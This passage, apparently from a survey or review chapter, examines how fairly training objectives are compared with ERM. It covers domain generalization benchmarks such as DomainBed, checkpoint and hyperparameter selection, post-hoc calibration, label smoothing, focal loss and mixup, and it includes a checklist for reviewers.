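*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much these steps can change a conclusion. In domain generalization, a model trains on data from several sources (domains), such as different hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, and is then tested on a new one. Many papers had reported algorithms that beat ERM at this task, but they used different networks and datasets, and some did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters.

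The two researchers built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets. In the two datasets of handwritten digits, the domains differ in the angle of the digits (Rotated MNIST) or in how colour relates to the label (Colored MNIST). PACS, Office-Home and the much larger DomainNet mix photographs with other styles, such as paintings or clip art. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photos from four locations. For each domain, the researchers trained networks on the dataset's other domains and tested them on that one.

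Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm the same network (a ResNet-50, or a smaller one for digits), the same augmentation and a random search over 20 hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in total. They repeated the search as well as the training because one algorithm can beat another by drawing a lucky setting.

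They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- Training-domain validation picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one left out. It picks the setting with the best average and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains roughly as they differ from each other.
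- Oracle selection picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain. This is not a valid way to benchmark, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. To limit the damage, they allowed one look per setting and always used the final checkpoint.

The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets. "Features" are the network's internal description of an image.

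| Algorithm | How it departs from ERM | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | Blends examples from different domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | Uses meta-learning to practise transfer between domains | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
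| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features across domains | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | Matches the whole distribution of features | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | Makes features hard to trace to a domain | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | Does the same within each class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | Seeks features for which one linear classifier is best in every domain | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

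A few algorithms beat ERM under each selection rule, but none by more than one point. The choice of rule mattered more, since ERM's average ranged from 63.8 to 68.9 across the three rules. C-DANN did worse than ERM under all three, but comparing C-DANN tuned on the test domain with ERM tuned by training-domain validation would show an apparent gain of 1.7 points.

Even the small leads depend heavily on one dataset, Colored MNIST. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% on it and ERM 58.5%, but over the other six datasets ERM averaged 70.7% and IRM about 69%. MMD's leads under the second and third rules also disappear without Colored MNIST. Under training-domain validation, IRM and ERM both scored about 52% on Colored MNIST, probably because networks that rely on colour score well on validation images from the training domains.

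Three repetitions also limit how small a difference the study can detect. On Office-Home, under training-domain validation, CORAL averaged 68.6% and ERM 67.5%, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5. The standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors. With three runs per method, a t-test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. There are 56 such comparisons under each validation rule (eight alternatives on seven datasets), and about three of them would pass the test by chance if no alternative had any effect.

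DomainBed's ERM also beat the best earlier results on all four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspected the causes were a larger network, stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. The result suggests that many earlier algorithms had been compared with a weak version of ERM. Those algorithms might also improve with the same changes, so the result does not show that they are ineffective.

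Test data can also affect a study that follows its stated selection rule. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers may have used earlier test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters they search. They recommend testing each trained model on several domains, because one setting can't be fitted closely to all of them. In one experiment with photos that differed in background, oracle selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each of three test domains had its own setting, and by 0.72 points when all three shared one.

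### A 2026 benchmark where alternatives do win

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the DomainBed approach to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on action recognition, motor fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, selected the best settings by validation on the training domains, and averaged the results over three seeds.

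They concluded that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. Their numbers are more favourable to the alternatives than that. The table shows mean accuracy for ERM and three of the methods:

| Task | ERM | MOOSA | CMRF | MBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
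| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 74.9 | 69.1 |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 62.3 |

The two action tasks also come with three other combinations of inputs, making ten comparisons in total. MOOSA, CMRF and a third method, JAT, had higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten. The gains ranged from less than half a point to more than eight, and the best method changed from task to task. MBCD was best on kitchen actions with video and sound but worst of the nine methods on motor faults.

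These results compare whole training recipes, so they don't show that a different loss would be enough to beat ERM. MOOSA adds training tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from several kinds of input, and MBCD uses a running average of the network's weights as a teacher. ERM had neither. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to add these parts to ERM where possible, or remove them from the alternatives one at a time.

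A paper that reports only accuracy gives little evidence about calibration or rejection, because higher accuracy does not always come with more useful confidence scores. On the second task, CMRF was slightly more accurate than ERM, but its confidence scores were the worst of the nine methods at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.81 for ERM). CMRF was still second best at detecting anomalous inputs (0.59, against 0.57 for ERM), while MOOSA, the most accurate method, scored only 0.55.

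### Choosing the checkpoint

Researchers often keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. This loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after ideal recalibration. The two errors often reach their minimums at different times because overconfidence can grow late in training while accuracy still improves. When this happens, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss has neither the lowest calibration error nor the lowest refinement error.

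Berta and colleagues propose to "refine, then calibrate". After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they fit a temperature on the validation data and record the loss after scaling. They keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss and apply temperature scaling to it. This avoids rejecting a late checkpoint for overconfidence that scaling would largely remove.

To test this, they trained two kinds of network ten times each on three image datasets, for 300 epochs, and held back 10% of the training images for validation. They applied temperature scaling to every chosen checkpoint, so the rules differed only in which epoch they picked. On CIFAR-100 the test cross-entropy was:

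| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation cross-entropy | 1.015 | 0.798 |
| Lowest validation Brier score | 1.014 | 0.803 |
| Highest validation accuracy | 1.001 | 0.791 |
| Lowest validation cross-entropy after temperature scaling | 0.983 | 0.771 |

The new rule lowered the loss by about 3% compared with the usual one, while accuracy hardly changed. The reduction was smaller for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and there was almost none on house numbers. On tabular data, the rule helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were too noisy to judge.

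Berta and colleagues compared ways of choosing a checkpoint, not training objectives. Their decomposition nevertheless implies that selection by raw validation loss can favour one objective over another. Suppose that we compare ERM with a new objective that holds confidence down, and that the validation losses are as follows:

| | Epoch 100: calibration + refinement | Epoch 250: calibration + refinement |
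|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.00 | 0.20 + 0.85 = 1.05 |
| New objective | 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.00 | 0.04 + 0.88 = 0.92 |

Selecting checkpoints by raw validation loss, the usual rule, gives epoch 100 for ERM and epoch 250 for the new objective. If temperature scaling then removes all the calibration error, the new objective has the lower loss, 0.88 compared with 0.95 for ERM. But ERM's checkpoint at epoch 250 would have reached 0.85 after scaling, which is better than either. It was excluded because of miscalibration that adjusting a single temperature parameter could have corrected.

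A fair comparison uses the same measure to select models for every objective. Each method's own training loss is unsuitable because a loss with an added penalty or softened labels measures something different from plain cross-entropy. If the comparison is about the quality of probabilities, cross-entropy after temperature scaling is a good choice.

### Results before and after calibration

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, showed why the last of the six steps matters. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with three alternatives that limit confidence: label smoothing, an L1 penalty on large logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. The table shows ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

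| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before scaling, cross-entropy had the highest calibration error on every dataset. After scaling, it had the lowest on three of the four, although its margins over focal loss on house numbers and over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 are too small to be meaningful. On the fourth dataset, the newsgroup texts, the L1 penalty had the lowest error.

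The fitted temperatures help explain the reversal. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with cross-entropy needed a temperature of 2.51, so much of its calibration error was general overconfidence, which scaling removes. With label smoothing, the best temperature was 0.96, which barely changes the confidences. The average confidence was already about right, but the network was still overconfident on the images it was least sure about, and a single temperature can't correct that. Wang and colleagues argue that penalising confidence also erases information about which examples are hard. They also tried an inverse focal loss, which makes networks more overconfident, and in some cases it gave better calibration after scaling than cross-entropy did.

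Their own protocol was not entirely fair, because they chose the strength of each alternative by its ECE on the test data. This makes the alternatives look too good before temperature scaling. It may also hurt them after scaling, because the best strength could be different for a network that will be scaled. It would be better to choose the strength by validation loss after scaling. ECE also does not measure refinement, and focal loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to 87.8%. The networks were small by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer models.

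Temperature scaling is only one of many post-hoc methods. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compared dozens of them on about 1,800 pairs of a dataset and a trained model, mostly with tabular data but also with images. The models stay fixed. Each method learns a function g that corrects a model's probabilities f(x) on validation data, and its score is the post-hoc improvement on the test data:

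$$\Phi(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(g(f(x_i)), y_i)$$

The main results use the Brier score as the loss ℓ. No correction of the outputs can lower the true refinement error, so apart from sampling noise, any improvement must come from better calibration. If a correction blurs useful differences between predictions, the refinement error rises and Φ falls, so Φ does not reward the constant-confidence trick. The benchmark combines the results using a win rate, which is the share of competing methods that a method beats, and counts "no correction" as a competitor.

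The best methods for two-class problems fit a smooth logistic curve with two or three parameters. For problems with more classes, structured matrix scaling did best overall. It multiplies the log-probabilities by a matrix, which lets it correct classes differently, and adds penalties that keep it from overfitting. Its win rate on images was close to 0.95, while uncorrected predictions stayed below 0.2. Matrix scaling without those penalties was hardly better than temperature scaling. On ImageNet, a matrix for 1,000 classes would need about a million parameters. There, an extension of temperature scaling that averages the scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution won almost every comparison.

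Calibration sometimes helped little. For older tabular models on two-class problems, uncorrected predictions had a win rate of about 0.5, and the best calibration method reached only about 0.6. Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

Temperature scaling is a reasonable minimum correction when comparing objectives, and one of the stronger methods in *CalArena* makes a stricter test. Objectives should be compared by the loss that remains after correction, not by Φ, which is largest for models that were badly calibrated to begin with. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, scaling cut ECE by 5.5 points for cross-entropy and by 0.2 for label smoothing, mainly because cross-entropy started out worse.

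Researchers should also test the calibrated models on shifted data, since good in-distribution calibration often does not carry over. They should still fit the temperature on in-distribution validation data, since fitting it on the shifted test set would use information that a real user lacks.

### Pretrained weights

Most of these comparisons start from pretrained weights, which may already contain much of what the test domain requires. To examine this, Yu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos and trained it further in two ways. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, while linear probing updates only the last layer and so relies more on pretraining and less on the training domains.

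On Office-Home, linear probing reached 67.9% on unseen domains and fine-tuning reached 65.5%. On PACS, the two methods were almost equal when the test domain was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but linear probing did much worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). In most cases, the more a test domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did compared with fine-tuning. An algorithm could therefore score well on a domain similar to ImageNet by preserving the pretrained features, even if it learned little from the training domains.

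Yu and colleagues call this a leak of test information and recommend training from scratch or from self-supervised weights, which are learned from unlabeled images. With one such set of weights, fine-tuning on Office-Home beat linear probing, 57.3% to 43.4%. Self-supervised features can be harder for a single layer to use, so this result does not prove that the leak is gone. With another set, linear probing reached only 7.5%. Changing the weights also lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy by about eight points, and few people would deploy the weaker model. It seems better to run the comparison with both kinds of weights and see whether the ranking of the objectives changes.

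The starting model can matter far more than the objective. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on recognizing actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Its largest version scored 91.1% with no training on the task. The best method trained on video and sound scored 71.0%, and a network trained on the test domain itself scored 92.8%. On kitchen actions, however, CLIP scored only 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ERM. Some of the difference may come from CLIP's architecture, and its pretraining data may overlap with the test domains. A comparison that gives only the new method a stronger starting model can't isolate the effect of the objective.

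### A checklist for reviewers

- **Baseline:** Is the ERM result at least as good as the best published one for the same network and data? If it is lower, the authors may have beaten a poorly tuned baseline.
- **Ingredients:** Did ERM get the same starting weights, augmentation, extra data and weight averaging? If not, is there a test that removes these parts one by one?
- **Budget:** How many hyperparameter settings did the authors try for each method? An objective with an additional hyperparameter should not get additional trials.
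- **Selection:** Which data chose the settings and the checkpoint, and did every row of the table follow the same rule, including numbers copied from other papers?
- **Test data:** Is there at least one shifted test set and one set of anomalies that the authors did not use during development?
- **Noise:** Do the repeated runs include a new hyperparameter search? Is the gain large compared with the variation between runs and the number of comparisons?
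- **Breadth:** Does the average gain survive if one leaves out the most favourable dataset?
- **Calibration:** Does the paper report a proper loss as well as ECE, before and after the same post-hoc method, on both in-distribution and shifted data?
- **Rejection:** Did the authors try the same anomaly scores with every objective?

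## Softening the labels or the loss

Several training objectives counteract the overconfidence that ERM can produce, either by softening the labels or by penalising confidence. They need no extra data and take only a few lines of code. Models trained with them often have better calibrated raw confidence scores than ERM models, but most of this advantage disappears once every model gets the same post-hoc calibration. Label smoothing, a default in many ImageNet training recipes, also makes it harder to use a model's confidence to reject its wrong predictions.

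### How each method limits confidence

Label smoothing mixes the usual label y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, with an equal share for each of the K classes:

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-a)\,y_k + \frac{a}{K}$$

With three diagnoses and a strength a of 0.1, the label for a melanoma changes from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Cross-entropy against this label is lowest when the network outputs these probabilities. The top logit is then about 3.3 above the other two, and a larger gap raises the loss.

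Entropy regularisation keeps the label and subtracts a multiple of the entropy H, which measures how evenly the prediction spreads its probability:

$$L = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here p_y is the probability of the true class. Both methods penalise predictions that are far from uniform. The label smoothing penalty grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, while the entropy penalty is bounded. With three classes and an entropy penalty weight of β = 0.1, the loss on a training example keeps falling until the logit gap reaches about 10, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9999.

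Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network gets an example right:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_y$$

In the skin-lesion example, the network gives melanoma a probability of 0.67 and basal cell carcinoma 0.09. If the lesion is a melanoma, focal loss with γ = 3 cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.015. If it is a basal cell carcinoma, the loss only falls from 2.41 to 1.81. Examples that the network already classifies well therefore have almost no influence on training. *MaxEnt Loss* (Neo, Winkler and Chen, 2024) describes focal loss as cross-entropy with an added entropy term. With γ = 1, the loss is −ln p_y + p_y ln p_y, where p_y ln p_y is the true class's contribution to the negative entropy.

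Mixup blends two random training examples, including their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A blend of 70% melanoma photo and 30% mole photo gets the label 0.7 melanoma, 0.3 mole. The ratio λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. One image nearly always dominates when α is small, and every ratio is equally likely when α is 1.

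Mixup implicitly applies label smoothing. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) use an earlier result to split mixup into a fixed shrinking of all inputs and labels towards their averages, plus random noise with zero mean. If the classes are equally common, shrinking the labels is exactly label smoothing, with a strength of 0.25 for α = 1 but only about 0.06 for α = 0.1.

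None of these objectives is a proper loss for the original labels. If 70% of lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas, a network that perfectly learned labels smoothed with a = 0.1 would predict melanoma with a probability of 0.66. The methods work by offsetting the overconfidence from memorising the training set. Whether the two errors cancel depends on the network, the data and the chosen strength.

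### Penalising calibration error directly

One could also add the calibration error itself to the loss. Ordinary ECE is unsuitable for gradient-based training because predictions jump abruptly from one bin to the next. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, assign every prediction partly to every bin. For a prediction with confidence c, the weight on the bin centred at ξ_j is proportional to exp(−(c − ξ_j)²/T). The resulting error changes smoothly with confidence, and a small T approximates ordinary binning.

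The constant-confidence trick satisfies such penalties, so they need to be combined with cross-entropy. They also stop working when a network memorises its training set, because its accuracy and confidence on those examples both approach 100%. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes, 2020) avoids this problem by computing a similar penalty on held-out examples.

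On CIFAR-100, Karandikar and colleagues cut ECE by 82% compared with cross-entropy, and by 70% compared with cross-entropy after post-hoc rescaling, with a 0.7% relative drop in accuracy. The improvement seems less reliable under distribution shift. Neo and colleagues tested another of Karandikar and colleagues' penalties, Soft AvUC, which favours low entropy on correct predictions and high entropy on wrong ones. The table shows ECE in percent without post-hoc calibration, with accuracy in brackets.

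| Shifted test data | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Soft AvUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 14.5 (77.9) | 9.3 (77.8) | 10.7 (72.3) |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 10.2 (52.5) | 8.8 (52.8) | 11.7 (47.7) |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), distorted | 15.7 (25.2) | 13.9 (24.4) | 10.8 (21.8) |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 15.5 (81.7) | 12.4 (83.3) | 15.6 (80.0) |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 30.6 (52.2) | 20.8 (53.4) | 18.7 (51.1) |
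| Satellite images | 39.8 (64.9) | 33.1 (64.9) | 12.7 (66.9) |

Focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on all six, with about the same accuracy on most of them. Soft AvUC was better calibrated on four but lost several points of accuracy on the distorted images. Raw ECE depends on more than how strongly a loss restrains confidence, since even inverse focal loss, which makes networks more confident, had an ECE of only 15.7% on the satellite images.

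### Five losses on eight real shifts

These raw scores leave open whether focal loss achieves anything that a fitted temperature would not. Mélanie Roschewitz and colleagues examined that question on a larger scale in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

Four of their eight tasks are medical: tissue slides with different staining, chest X-rays from another source, retina photos from other countries and equipment, and mammograms from other scanners. Two use everyday photos in which the subtypes within each class change, as when a dog class contains new breeds. The last two use wildlife photos from new locations, and clip art, sketches and other styles in place of photographs.

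For each task, they trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four or five foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data), using each of five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, and focal loss. This produced 420 networks, one per combination. They used the same smoothing and entropy strengths (0.05 and 0.1) for every task and chose them by average in-distribution calibration, so the shifted test sets did not influence them.

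Without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation worked best. Among networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two tasks with changing subtypes, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone. Accuracy was similar for all five losses, so the gain came from better confidence scores.

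Roschewitz and colleagues then applied post-hoc methods to every network. These included temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. Afterwards, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy. For nearly all the post-hoc methods, a rank-based test found no significant differences between the losses. Differences may still exist, since each combination was trained only once, but they would be too small or too irregular to guide the choice of loss.

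#### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Changing the calibration data helped more than changing the loss. The researchers added photographs of textures, such as fabrics, to the data used for fitting the temperature, and labelled each one with equal probability for every class. A network should have low confidence on a texture, so these images favour a higher temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images gave a good balance for most methods and datasets.

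Temperature scaling with textures improved calibration under shift on every task and with every loss, even for medical images, which look nothing like textures. It follows the rule against fitting on the shifted test set, because anyone can collect unrelated photos. It was also at least as good as energy-based calibration, which needs such images too. That suggests energy-based calibration's earlier success came from the extra images, not its more complex formula. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts confidence according to an input's distance from known data, helped on mammograms, hurt in some cases on tissue slides and changed little on several other tasks.

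Networks trained with the combined penalty and no post-hoc step did not differ significantly under distribution shift from those calibrated with textures. The combined penalty is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has to use a model's raw outputs.

Improving calibration under shift made in-distribution calibration worse on five of the eight tasks, most clearly with textures. Suppose a network's predictions at 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time on familiar data but 70% of the time on shifted data. Any single temperature that corrects its confidence on the shifted data will make it underconfident on the familiar data.

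#### Foundation models and ensembles

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both in-distribution and under shift, whatever the calibration method. Among the networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size, so size does not explain the difference. One architecture also did better when it started from pretrained weights than from random ones. The other findings carried over, with the combined penalty giving the best raw calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks and temperature scaling with textures still helping.

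Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members, but the best way to calibrate them differed from that for single networks. Scaling each member before averaging worked better than scaling the average under shift, but worse in-distribution. Adding textures often worsened their calibration on both kinds of data, probably because averaging already lowers confidence where the members disagree and the textures push it too low. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member.

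### Why label smoothing makes mistakes harder to reject

Label smoothing can harm selective classification, which depends on how confidence ranks right and wrong answers, even when post-hoc calibration gives the model the same ECE as one trained without smoothing. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that smoothing damages this ranking, and they derive a reason from the gradient of the loss.

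For one training example, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k. Label smoothing replaces y_k with (1 − a)y_k + a/K, so the derivative changes by

$$\Delta_k = \big[p_k - (1-a)y_k - \tfrac{a}{K}\big] - \big[p_k - y_k\big] = a\left(y_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves each logit opposite to its derivative, so a positive Δ pushes the logit down. If the network's top class is correct, y_k is 1 and smoothing pushes the top logit down by a(1 − 1/K). If the top class is wrong, y_k is 0 and smoothing pushes the top logit up by a/K. With a = 0.1, these amounts are 0.067 and 0.033 for three classes, and 0.0999 and 0.0001 for 1,000 classes.

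The a/K term shifts every logit equally, so softmax ignores it. The remaining term is a downward push of size a on the true class's logit. This push lowers the network's confidence when its prediction is right, but when the prediction is wrong, it lowers the logit of a correct class that was already ranked too low, so confidence in the wrong class does not fall.

This would not matter if networks learned their softened labels perfectly, because smoothing the true probabilities leaves their order unchanged. But networks fit some inputs better than others. Averaged over the possible labels of an input, the push on the top logit is

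$$a\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where P_error is the chance that the prediction is wrong. Of two predictions with the same confidence, smoothing therefore pushes down the more reliable one harder. Although the argument concerns training, Xia and colleagues found a matching pattern on test images. Among predictions with equal softmax confidence, the wrong ones had higher top logits in networks trained with smoothing. With plain cross-entropy, right and wrong predictions had similar top logits.

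To measure the damage, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, changing only the smoothing strength between runs. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the model had to answer every image. But as the model abstained more, its error fell more slowly than with cross-entropy, and stronger smoothing made this worse. When at most 1% of accepted answers could be wrong, every network trained with smoothing had coverage close to zero, meaning it had to abstain on almost every image. The same ranking problem appeared when networks labelled the individual pixels of street scenes. In one scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the one trained with smoothing was highly confident.

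Shifted data made the problem worse. In another test, the researchers mixed 40,000 ImageNet photos with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and had the ResNet-50 classify only the 9,088 images (10%) on which it was most confident.

| Smoothing strength | Error on accepted photos (%) | Error on accepted sketches (%) | Accepted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1.2 | 6.4 | 168 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 470 |
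| 0.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 | 774 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 905 |

With the vision transformer, accepted mistakes rose from 125 without smoothing to 548 with the strongest smoothing. The effect also appeared on small tabular and text datasets, but it was weaker on the tabular ones, which had too few errors for a precise estimate.

#### Repairing the ranking after training

A simple correction recovers most of the loss without retraining. Instead of softmax confidence, one ranks predictions by the top logit divided by the overall size of the logits:

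$$s(z) = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

Xia and colleagues use validation data to choose p from the whole numbers 1 to 8. Logits of (3, 2, 1) and (5, 4, 3) give the same softmax confidence of 0.67, but with p = 2 their scores are 0.80 and 0.71. At a given confidence, a higher top logit is a sign of a mistake after label smoothing, and it lowers the score. In practice, they first subtract the mean of all the logits. This would make the two scores in the example equal, but with 1,000 classes the mean was already close to zero, so the step changed little.

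Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to networks trained with cross-entropy in selective classification, without changing the predicted classes. It hardly helped the networks trained with cross-entropy, whose top logits carry little extra information about mistakes. The new score only ranks predictions, so a user who also wants probabilities has to calibrate them separately.

### Does mixup improve calibration?

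The first large study of mixup's effect on calibration, *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019), found lower calibration error on several image and text datasets. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 2.3% to 1.9% at a mixing strength α of 0.4, but rose to 10% at α = 1 because the network had become underconfident. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 4.9% to 3.5% at α = 0.5 and rose to 9.1% at α = 1. Mixup also improved detection of images from unseen classes, raising the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83 in a test with one network and one training set. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, later proved that mixup can improve calibration in a high-dimensional setting.

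Maroñas and colleagues got the opposite result on four of five datasets. Mixup raised their networks' average ECE from 3.4% to 4.4% on CIFAR-10, from 1.9% to 5.0% on house numbers, from 2.4% to 14.2% on bird species and from 2.1% to 18.1% on car models. It lowered ECE only on CIFAR-100, from 11.6% to 3.7%. They suggest that their deeper networks explain the disagreement. A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. Mixup lowers confidence, which helped where the ordinary network was badly overconfident and hurt where it was already fairly well calibrated.

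Wang, Li and colleagues found that mixing strength and post-hoc calibration explain much of the conflict. They trained four sizes of ResNet on four datasets at three mixing strengths. Mixup had the lower raw ECE in nearly 60% of cases, but after temperature scaling it had the higher ECE in nearly 82%. At α = 0.1, its ECE was lower in 14 of 16 comparisons before scaling and in 5 after. At α = 1, it was lower in 7 before scaling and in 1 after.

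Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, saw much the same pattern with a ResNet-101. Each cell shows the ERM result, then the mixup result, in percent.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0 → 94.8 | 74.3 → 77.5 | 65.7 → 67.8 |
| ECE | 4.30 → 2.20 | 14.33 → 5.77 | 4.03 → 5.49 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.58 → 1.47 | 1.82 → 2.58 | 1.62 → 1.93 |
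| Accuracy on distorted images | 72.4 → 77.5 | 48.0 → 53.2 | – |
| ECE on distorted images | 21.80 → 14.25 | 31.97 → 17.73 | – |

After temperature scaling, ERM had the lower calibration error on all three datasets, though by less than one percentage point. Mixup's advantage on distorted images was much larger, and it also had a lower ECE on two natural variants of ImageNet. But these shifted results were measured without temperature scaling, so they do not show how much of the advantage would remain after it. Mixup's accuracy gain of about five points on distorted images is more direct evidence of robustness, because temperature scaling does not change accuracy.

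Both sides trace their findings to the softened labels. When Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but kept the label of the nearer one, the calibration benefit disappeared. Wang, Li and colleagues found that variants with softened labels were worse after temperature scaling, while variants with ordinary labels could be calibrated well but lost mixup's accuracy gain. This fits Wang, Feng and Zhang's view that penalising confidence erases useful information.

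Comparing models only by ECE can still be unfair to mixup, because ECE ignores refinement. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, Bouniot and colleagues found that mixup at α = 0.5 raised ECE from 3.7% to 6.9% but lowered the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.075. Its predictions were better overall despite worse calibration, and temperature scaling can remove much of a general underconfidence.

There is also evidence that ERM with temperature scaling is not always enough. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports an ECE of 22.6% for scaled ERM and 7.1% for unscaled mixup in one experiment with clean labels. In another, with 50% label noise, scaled ERM had an ECE of 55.4% and unscaled mixup 17.6%. When classes overlap or labels are wrong, the right confidence varies from input to input, and a single temperature cannot correct a network that is confident almost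 everywhere. But even with clean labels, the ECE for scaled ERM is many times higher than the 0.6 to 1.8% that Bouniot and colleagues measured, so the training or evaluation must have differed in other ways too.

Another explanation for mixup's uneven record is that many blended images look like nothing in the real world. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that confidence learned on such images transfers poorly to real ones. Bouniot and colleagues found that blending only similar images gave better calibration than blending dissimilar ones, so they designed a version of mixup that blends images more strongly the more similar they are. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.47% on CIFAR-10, 1.11% on CIFAR-100 and 1.06% on Tiny ImageNet, lower than ERM on all three. This suggests that the harm to calibration depends on how images are mixed, though the finding still needs independent confirmation.

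Mixup is riskier for ensembles. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that adding mixup worsened calibration for three ways of building an ensemble, because averaging and softened labels both lower confidence. It proposes applying mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident at that point in training.

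## Training for invariance across domains or for the worst group

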